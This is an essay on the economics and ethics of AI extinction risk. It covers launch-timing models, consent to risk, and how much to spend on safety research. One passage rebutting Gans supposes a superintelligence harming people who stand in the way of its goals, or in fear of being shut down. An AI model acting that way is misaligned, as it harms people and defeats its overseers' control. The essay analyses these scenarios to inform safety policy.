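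In Jones's model, the death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. He too concedes that his limits could be lower for the many people who think extinction is worse.

### Building it later

These calculations leave out Bengio's preferred option of finding the cures a bit later. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be best. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to allow for a delay. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is best under some assumptions.

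Bostrom examines delay in more detail. In the simplest version of his timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. He then finds the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starts at 1% | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
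|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays in the table occur when the initial risk is high and research lowers it by 1% to 10% a year. Slower progress favours an earlier launch because waiting adds little safety, and faster progress allows one because less waiting is needed.

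The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). These values give a threshold of 18.6%, and if the risk starts below that, it is best to launch immediately.

In this model, waiting to reduce a 1% risk is almost never worthwhile. With each year of delay, 2.5% of people lose their chance of a very long life, so even research certain to remove the risk would have to finish within about five months to be worth the wait. For a starting risk of 1%, Bostrom finds a delay worthwhile only if the risk falls by 99% a year, and even then the delay is less than two months.

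Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 a year gives the right life expectancy, but it implies that 200 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. At that rate, the formula implies that people facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 11 years, not eight months, and launch when the risk reaches about 6%. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction matters less for a 1% risk. Research that eliminated that risk could justify a delay of a little over a year instead of five months, which is still not long for research that nobody has yet shown to work.

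Discounting future years at 3% also changes the best choice for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, from launching now to waiting 29 years. Medical progress could make waiting less deadly. In Bostrom's example, people learn that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year delay would then expose them to less risk of death than ten years do now. Even so, Bostrom's practical advice is to develop superintelligence quickly and, if necessary, pause briefly before deploying it, when researchers would have the real system to study.

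### People who do not exist yet

Much longer delays can be justified if possible future people count. Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves this impersonal view for later work, but he took it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He now summarises that paper as showing that even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. For example, suppose humanity could survive for another billion years with a constant population. A year's delay in reaching a better world would lose about a billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth up to ten million years of delay. For existing people alone, the same reduction was worth about five months of delay in Bostrom's timing model.

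Waiting is still risky on the impersonal view, because something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this ongoing risk against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. Delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it lowers the AI risk by more than that year's chance of another catastrophe ending humanity. If other dangers amount to 0.1% a year and a safe superintelligence would remove them, a ten-year delay is about as dangerous as a 1% AI risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So the impersonal view doesn't always rule out a 1% risk, but it makes existing people's deaths from ageing a much weaker reason to take one.

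In Jones's model, if AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk. His lowest one-time limit in these calculations, with γ = 3, is 0.9%, which rules out a 1% risk even for infinite consumption. If AI also halves mortality, giving more weight to the future raises the limit above 90%, because the birth rate in his model stays fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever and the planner counts all the extra people. Jones shows that the limit can be high even without endless growth. If the number of births each year is constant, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount would accept up to a 50% risk for that. But both of these high limits assume that people must adopt the AI now or never. If the same treatments could come later at a lower risk, a planner who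 gave future people full weight would have strong reason to wait.

Philosophers have not settled which view is right. The usual objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Suppose parents can have a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. If they have the first child, they harm nobody, because that child would not otherwise have existed, yet the choice seems wrong to many people. Elliott, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, reports that this objection has lost some of its force, because more philosophers now accept that the choice is permissible and others have built person-affecting views that forbid it. He then develops a new dilemma from the same problem. Someone unsure which view is right can't simply use Bostrom's 97% or 33%, because both figures give future people no weight.

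### Who may accept the risk

A gamble can benefit people on average even if nobody has the right to take it for them. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Sweden, begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi driver who asks a family whether to try to jump the gap in a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

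The example is a weak argument against taking a 1% risk because saving five minutes is such a small benefit. The passengers should refuse by Bostrom's calculation too. If one of them were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the bridge, a 1% risk might well be worth taking. The driver should still ask the others, though, and people who build AI might not ask anyone.

The comparison with surgery is also weakest here. A patient can weigh the danger of an operation against the danger of the disease, and can refuse. Launching superintelligence is more like operating on everyone in the world at once, including people who are not ill and people who have refused, with a failure killing them all.

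Bostrom says that the best time to launch differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, and many won't live to see a later launch. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would gain on average from a launch if the risk were below 80%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25%. A 1% risk takes 18 days off the first person's life expectancy and about seven months off the second's. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. That is a reason for a planner to give their interests more weight, but it doesn't show that they or anyone else have agreed to the risk.

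The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. In his 2025 talk, Jones wondered whether log utility describes entrepreneurs, who may not be very risk averse. He also said that AI companies do not fully account for the risks they impose on everyone else. Binder found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. In Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises with consumption, so poor people would take larger risks than rich people to become better off, and no single limit on risk would suit all these groups.

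In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores what they want. He guesses that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is not a survey result, and people might answer differently if offered a cure for a disease they already had. But if he is right, a planner who launched the AI anyway would be overriding people's wishes for their own good, which Häggström rejects here, though he does not reject all paternalism.

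Bostrom cites a relevant survey, though it did not ask about extinction. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. He uses the result to argue that old people value further years of life, which supports his case for extending them. But the people who made decisions on the patients' behalf consistently overestimated how much time the patients would give up. If people judge that badly for a patient they know, a company or government has little reason to trust its guess about what 8 billion strangers would accept.

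Häggström's other main objection concerns future generations. Bostrom concludes that people's concern for others makes little difference to the timing, because grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance younger people who want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that this covers only people now alive, whereas he also cares about those who will live later. His point holds even on a person-affecting view, because if existing people want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that desire, whether or not the unborn have any claim of their own.

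Häggström asks for informed consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may go too far, so his minimum is the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and he worries that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone. He does not offer a rival calculation because he thinks the uncertainties are so large that a mathematical model would only lend his argument unearned prestige.

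A rule against exposing people to any risk without their consent would forbid driving and most other ordinary activities. One common justification for such risks in moral philosophy is reciprocity. Each driver endangers other people but also benefits from a system that lets everyone drive. This reasoning fits AI badly because a few companies create the danger, and people outside them can't create a comparable one in return, though they might share in the benefits.

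Another answer comes from contractualism, the theory that a policy is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky policy by each person's prospects beforehand or by how people fare in the end. The disagreement matters most when a policy is sure to kill somebody, because the victims then die for everyone else's benefit. Extinction is different, since either everyone dies or nobody does, and nobody benefits from another person's death. A 1% risk that improved every person's prospects might therefore pass both tests. But someone who would gain little from a longer life, or who wants above all for humanity to continue, could still reasonably object.

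A majority vote would not remove that objection, because the minority would face the same danger as everyone else. Informed consent would also be hard to obtain, since voters would need to know how large the risk was and what benefits to expect, and Bengio himself declines to put a number on the risk. A ban would also harm people, such as a dying person left without a treatment that AI might have found. However, most people think that exposing someone to a new danger needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue them from an old one. On that view, developers need consent to proceed, but people who want them to wait do not need consent for the delay.

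Requiring consent can also lead to a different decision than setting a limit on risk. A well-informed majority might accept a 5% risk, far above Russell's limit, or refuse a risk of 1 in a billion, which his limit would allow. Safety research that only lowers the risk doesn't need such a vote, because it exposes nobody to a new danger, though people might still object to paying for it.

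## How much a 1% extinction risk is worth paying to reduce

How much people should pay depends on how much they value avoiding a 1% risk of death and how much of that risk their money would remove. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway, whereas his earlier paper asked how much risk AI's benefits could justify. He first calculates that if a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

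People would not have to pay the $100,000 each in one year, because it is the price of removing a risk to the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years in which the catastrophe might happen and gets 5% to 10% of income a year. The full amount would be worth paying only if it were certain to remove the whole risk. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of removing it would be worth about $10,000 a person.

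### A rule with three factors

To allow for spending that removes only part of the risk, Jones models a single person who stands for everyone. This person has an income y, spends x on lowering the risk and consumes the rest, c. Extinction, if it comes, comes at the end of the period with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. V is the welfare the person can expect afterwards by surviving, and β discounts it to the present. The person chooses x to maximise

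u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

One more dollar spent on safety costs u′(c), the welfare that the dollar would have bought as consumption. It gains −δ′(x) × βV, the fall in the risk multiplied by the value of surviving. At the best level of spending the cost and the gain are equal. Multiplying both by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

x/c = [−δ′(x) × x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c) × c)].

Jones multiplies three numbers to estimate the share of GDP worth spending. The first is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value, at which 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The second is the risk itself, 1%. The third is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three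 gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

The rule multiplies its factors together, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the answer tenfold. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% gets 0.18%, as does someone who accepts the 1% risk but thinks the responsiveness is 0.001.

### The calibrated model

Responsiveness is unlikely to stay constant as spending grows, so Jones also gives the risk a specific formula:

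δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that unlimited spending could remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes it. He sets α from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A 40-year-old will be 50 when the risk arrives, so after a small discount the life at stake is worth about 120 years of consumption instead of 180.

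With these values, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
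| Spending can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

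The best amount to spend can fall when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share to spend is lower than in the baseline because less money is needed.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from a range. The initial risk, for example, was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 2%, and the fraction of it that could be removed anywhere from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean that spending 1% of GDP has a 65% chance of being right.

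The runs with no spending combine a low risk with ineffective spending. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero when ξ × T × W is less than 1, where ξ is the effectiveness of spending, T is the number of years until the risk arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective, so in either case the best amount to spend is zero.

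### A check against the value of a life

The baseline is harder to justify than these results suggest. In slides from August 2025, Jones explains that the baseline means spending a year's GDP to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 a person. The recommended policy also costs more than its benefit is worth by this measure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, and the reduction from 1% to 0.67% is worth $33,000.

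The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones treats the ten years as a single period, so one unit of income in the model is ten years' income. He enters the value of remaining life as about 120 units, but that is its value in years of consumption. In ten-year units, it is about 12. Relative to the cost of protecting it, life in the model is therefore worth ten times what his own $10 million figure implies.

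With matching units, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The baseline product is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero in every other case in the table except the last, which counts one future generation. There, the best share falls from 29.5% to about 5%. The simulations use the same formula, so they also overstate how much to spend.

The short calculation still holds, because it only estimates the value of removing the risk. The 1.8% figure also holds as a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 a person. Spread over ten years, that is $100 a person a year, or $34 billion a year for the 340 million people in the United States. This would still be a large programme, but the figure depends on the guess of 0.01 for responsiveness.

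### How effective the spending would have to be

Anyone who accepts the $10 million figure can work out, without the full model, how effective a safety programme must be. An extra $1 billion is worth spending if it prevents at least 100 expected deaths. If only American lives count, the spending must lower the probability of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. If all 8 billion people's lives are valued at the same $10 million, a reduction of 1 in 80 million is enough, although people in poorer countries would pay less for the same reduction in risk.

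The more a programme costs, the more it must reduce the risk to be worth funding. Jones claims at the end of his slides that spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. A one-off programme of that size would have to lower a 1% risk to about 0.997% to be worth its cost to Americans alone. Spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would cost roughly $3 trillion and would have to lower the risk to about 0.91%.

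Nobody has measured how much any of this spending would lower the risk. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the 0.01 in his conference slides on Jones's paper (*Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*). A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), a forum post about the paper, asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The commenter also pointed out that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If some of them are right, some safety spending raises the risk, but in Jones's formula the risk can only fall as spending rises.

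Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the starting risk is higher. These figures come from a calibration that assumes how productive safety research is, not from observing its effects. They show how much the research could be worth if that assumption is right.

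### Covid-19, asteroids and the price of a life

Jones also argues that Americans have already paid on this scale to avoid a smaller danger. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones doesn't claim 4% was the right amount. In a 2020 paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

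The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend on AI safety. The 0.3% measures how dangerous the disease was, but the value of the sacrifice depends on how many deaths it prevented. Lashkari adds that Covid was clearly killing people and the cost of avoiding it was well defined, while the risk from AI is more speculative and what the money would buy is less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison, and puts US spending on preventing it at about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

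The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that a country that prevents extinction also saves everyone else, so nobody can protect themselves first, as people did by staying at home during the pandemic. She accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in lowering the risk, but she doubts that the value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to prevent everyone from dying.

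Asteroid defence is one way to test this. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an impact that would destroy all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,000 expected American deaths. She generously puts the cost at $3 billion, or about $0.75 million for each life saved, which is a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million benchmark for the same ten-year horizon.

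A low cost per life may mean that asteroid defence is a bargain, rather than that people place a low value on life. A cheap vaccine, for example, can save lives for far less than people would pay. Chevalier's inference depends on her assumption that further spending would have saved lives at the same cost, in which case the government passed up the chance to save more lives at $0.75 million each. If the next improvement would have cost much more, the implied value of a life is higher. She acknowledges this, but still thinks that spending is probably low by the usual standard.

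Low spending doesn't seem to reflect public indifference either. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. Spending may be low because people find very small probabilities hard to judge, or because countries leave the cost to others. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse with AI because building AI is profitable. If rich countries restrained their own companies for the sake of safety, other countries might take more risks to gain an advantage.

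Applying the $10 million figure to a risk as large as 1% is also a problem. Paying about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk hardly changes how someone lives, but paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk would leave most people much poorer, and each further dollar would hurt more. A person might therefore pay much less than 100 times as much to avoid a risk 100 times as large. Jones's full model allows for this, since losing a dollar reduces welfare more as consumption falls, but his short calculation does not.

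### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use smaller changes in risk and count only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. From these, Shulman and Thornley calculate a combined risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

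They then propose measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and judge that together these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

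Under assumptions they find more reasonable, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. They avoid basing the case on future generations because many people reject the idea that failing to create those generations would be an overwhelming loss. Governments that accepted this idea would also have to impose extreme costs on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject.

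But very little of the money is for AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest pays for defence against pandemics, so the whole package could pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing. On their cautious figures, $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% a decade, so the money would have to remove about 1/700 of the AI risk for a decade. That seems a small reduction, but no experiment shows that AI safety research achieves it.

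They are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending reduces risk. In his baseline, the first $400 billion lowers the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth of the reduction they expect from the same amount. Some of the gap may be real, because the hazards and measures differ, and vaccines and pathogen detection are better understood than AI safety. But neither figure comes from data, and the gap is large enough to change whether the spending is worthwhile.

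Shulman and Thornley also expect returns on safety spending to fall steeply, because measures overlap. Suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and then a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would remove half a percentage point of risk. An early-warning system that halves the chance of destruction after an escape would also remove half a point on its own, but only a quarter of a point if the laboratories are already safer. So a strong case for the first $10 billion of safety spending may not justify the hundredth $10 billion.

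### Reasons people might not pay

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that spending money can reduce the risk. He thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari similarly criticizes Jones's model for separating safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. If safety mainly means slowing down, its benefits have to be weighed against the delay to economic growth and medical advances.

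Gans's view is too pessimistic if safety research works without slowing AI. In Li Gan's model, taking computing power for safety research only from customers reduces the risk almost as much as the best policy tested that also cuts capability research. But the model assumes that safety research works, so it can't be used to test whether Gans is right.

Gans then argues that AI's value also makes it less dangerous. He says the usual account is that a superintelligence would kill people because it feared they would threaten its existence. Since people have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them, he argues, it would have no reason to attack. This addresses only one version of the danger. Companies replace useful systems when better ones are available, so being valuable doesn't protect a particular AI from being shut down. An AI might also harm people because they were in the way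 of some other goal. Gans himself worries about malicious people using AI, which his argument doesn't address.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a different reason for underspending. They argue that people become less patient when they think extinction is more likely. If the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes is m and the yearly chance of extinction is M, a selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M). Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore m in a stable population, but not M, because their descendants can outlive them but would not survive extinction. Greater fear of extinction therefore makes every long-term investment look less worthwhile, including investment in preventing extinction.

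A 1% extinction risk over a decade is about 0.1% a year, which reduces the weight of welfare 50 years away by only about 5%. Growiec and Prettner report that economists' models typically discount the future by around 5% a year, and that the average rate found in experiments is about 33%, so adding 0.1 percentage points would hardly change anyone's decisions.

Their model also leaves out the choice of how much to spend on safety. Jones's model includes it, and there a higher one-time risk makes spending more worthwhile because there is more risk to remove. The paradox is stronger if the danger recurs every year forever, because the same reduction is then worth much more when the yearly risk is already low. At a constant yearly risk of 1%, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and lowering the risk to 0.9% adds 11 years. Lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500.

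Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe a measure will work can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time, which makes them more patient again. This is unlikely to help unproven research, because its supporters can't honestly promise that it will work.

### What people spend now

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but that figure is now out of date. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025 and that its running total grew by $177 million in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $350 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. The 2026 figures add up to nearly $500 million a year, although part of that is only planned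 and some may go to other causes.

The companies' own spending is harder to estimate. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a count by the research firm Glass.ai, which searched public sources in early 2026 and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. xAI did not reply, and the other three companies said the count was too low but did not give a better one. Anthropic has estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

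If each of the 373 people costs $1 million a year, which is only a guess, their employers spend about $370 million a year on them. Adding the three funders' spending brings the total to just under $900 million, excluding computing power. The true figure could be several times higher. But even $5 billion would be 0.016% of US GDP, and about a seventh of the $34 billion a year that Jones's three-factor rule supports when the spending is spread over ten years.

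In January 2026 Jones was still recommending spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). That is over half of the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expects AI-related investment in the United States to reach in 2026, and more than $800 million a year for each of the 373 people Glass.ai found. A field that small would need years before it could use that much money well, but it could absorb another $1 billion much sooner. That $1 billion would be worth spending for Americans alone if it lowered the risk by just 3 in 10 million.

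## What a research programme that may fail is worth

A funder considering a particular programme has to estimate how much it would lower the risk. The reduction to expect is the product of five numbers:

probability of catastrophe × chance that the programme succeeds × share of the risk that success removes × chance that developers adopt the result in time × chance that nobody else would have found it in time.

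Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 1%, the programme has a 10% chance of success, and success would remove a fifth of the risk. Suppose also that developers have a 25% chance of adopting the result in time, and that there is a 40% chance nobody else would have found it. The programme's chance of preventing extinction is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 1 in 50,000. In expectation, the programme removes 0.2% of the risk.

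Each probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions are met, because multiplying averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose the research problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the programme has an 18% chance of solving it and others have a 90% chance. If it is hard, the programme has a 2% chance and others have a 10% chance. On average, the programme has a 10% chance of success and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would succeed, which multiply to 5%. The true chance that the programme succeeds where nobody else would is 1.8%, because it succeeds mostly when others do too.

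Somebody else would often have done the research that developers are likely to adopt. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is often performance. Limiting AI to what it could do in 2010 would be safe, for example, but few companies would agree to it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, spread easily because it also made models more useful, so companies would probably have developed it without a donor's help. A method with a high safety tax may need a donor, but companies may never use it.

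### Wiblin's team of five

In Wiblin's 2015 example, someone working on AI safety might believe there is a 10% chance that people create a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that the safety problem can be solved if people work on it harder and earlier. They might also believe that a team of five suitable people, working on it for the rest of their careers, would contribute 1% of that 30%. Multiplying the three figures gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% for each member. Wiblin was answering the charge that such work depends on infinitesimal odds, and he thought these odds were comparable to those in basic science.

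His 10% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not that it kills everyone. To get the team's chance of preventing extinction, his result has to be multiplied by the chance of extinction if the problem stays unsolved. If that is 10%, the team's chance falls to 0.003%, which still equals 240,000 expected lives saved in a population of 8 billion.

The 1% contribution is the hardest number to defend. Wiblin checked it by noting that five people would increase the effort at the time by 20%, which implies a field of about 25 people. The same team would add 1.3% to the 373 people Glass.ai found at four companies in 2026. If a team's contribution is proportional to how much it enlarges the field, Wiblin's 1% falls to about 0.07% and his 0.03% to 0.002%.

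Wiblin also said the safety problem might turn out to be imaginary, fairly easy, a close call or almost impossible. Extra researchers matter mainly if it is a close call, and he thought people had done too little work to know whether it was.

### Why almost every programme breaks even

For example, if we count only the 340 million people in the United States and value each life at $10 million, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A $30 million programme would cover its cost if it removed about one part in 1.1 million of that risk, which would save three expected lives. With the invented figures above for the share of risk removed, adoption and what others would have found, a 1 in 23,000 chance of success is enough.

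Nobody can tell from a research proposal whether its chance of success is 1 in 23,000 or 1 in a million. Nearly every programme with a plausible account of how it would lower the risk will therefore seem worth funding. If 1,000 teams each asked for $30 million, the calculation could justify funding all of them, at a cost of $30 billion, and a funder with $300 million would still not know which ten to choose.

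To choose, the funder has to compare each programme with the best alternative use of the same people and money. Suppose a programme would remove one part in 100,000 of the risk, a benefit worth $340 million, or more than 11 times the programme's cost. If its researchers would otherwise have removed one part in 10,000, worth $3.4 billion, funding the programme loses about $3 billion of benefit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a critique of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), calls for closer scrutiny of these opportunity costs. The opportunity costs are highest where good researchers are scarce, because a donor can raise more money faster than anyone can train more experts.

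The comparison should also use marginal returns, meaning what the next researcher or dollar adds. Gan assumes, for instance, that doubling the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. A funder would need a measured figure for each approach.

### Research of unknown difficulty

A funder can estimate returns even without knowing how hard a problem is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supposes that researchers solve a problem once they have spent a certain amount on it, D, and not before. They know only that D lies between x and y, and they think each doubling of cost within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that they succeed by the time they have spent z is then

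ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If they spend z dollars without success, and would have recognised success, they can rule out every cost below z. The chance of success from the next dollar is then 1/(z × ln(y/z)).

Suppose a safety problem might cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion to solve. The table applies the formula to the next $30 million of spending. The last column assumes an initial 50% chance that the problem is insoluble, which rises with each failure.

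| Already spent without success | Chance that the next $30 million solves it, if it is soluble | Chance if it may be insoluble |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 10% |
| $100 million | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| $1 billion | 1.3% | 0.3% |

This is the main justification for funding research of unknown difficulty. If people don't know how hard a problem is, it might be easy, and the cheapest way to find out is to try. A wrong guess about the upper limit matters surprisingly little. Raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion lowers the first figure in the table only from 20% to 15%.

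The model works poorly when part of the cost is already known. If every safety method would need $1 billion of testing on advanced systems before anyone could rely on it, spending less than that can't solve the problem, however easy the idea behind the method turns out to be.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt uses these chances to estimate the benefit of each dollar spent. For nuclear fusion, he assumes research spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year if it works, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Dividing 0.5 × $1 trillion by $5 billion × ln(100) gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. He counts only the benefit of solving the problem earlier, because somebody usually solves it later if one funder holds back.

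Finding a solution earlier prevents extinction only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened in the time gained. If a 1% risk were spread evenly over ten years, research that brought a complete solution forward by six months would remove about 0.05 percentage points, a twentieth of the total. If all the risk came from a single launch, the research would help only if the launch fell within those six months.

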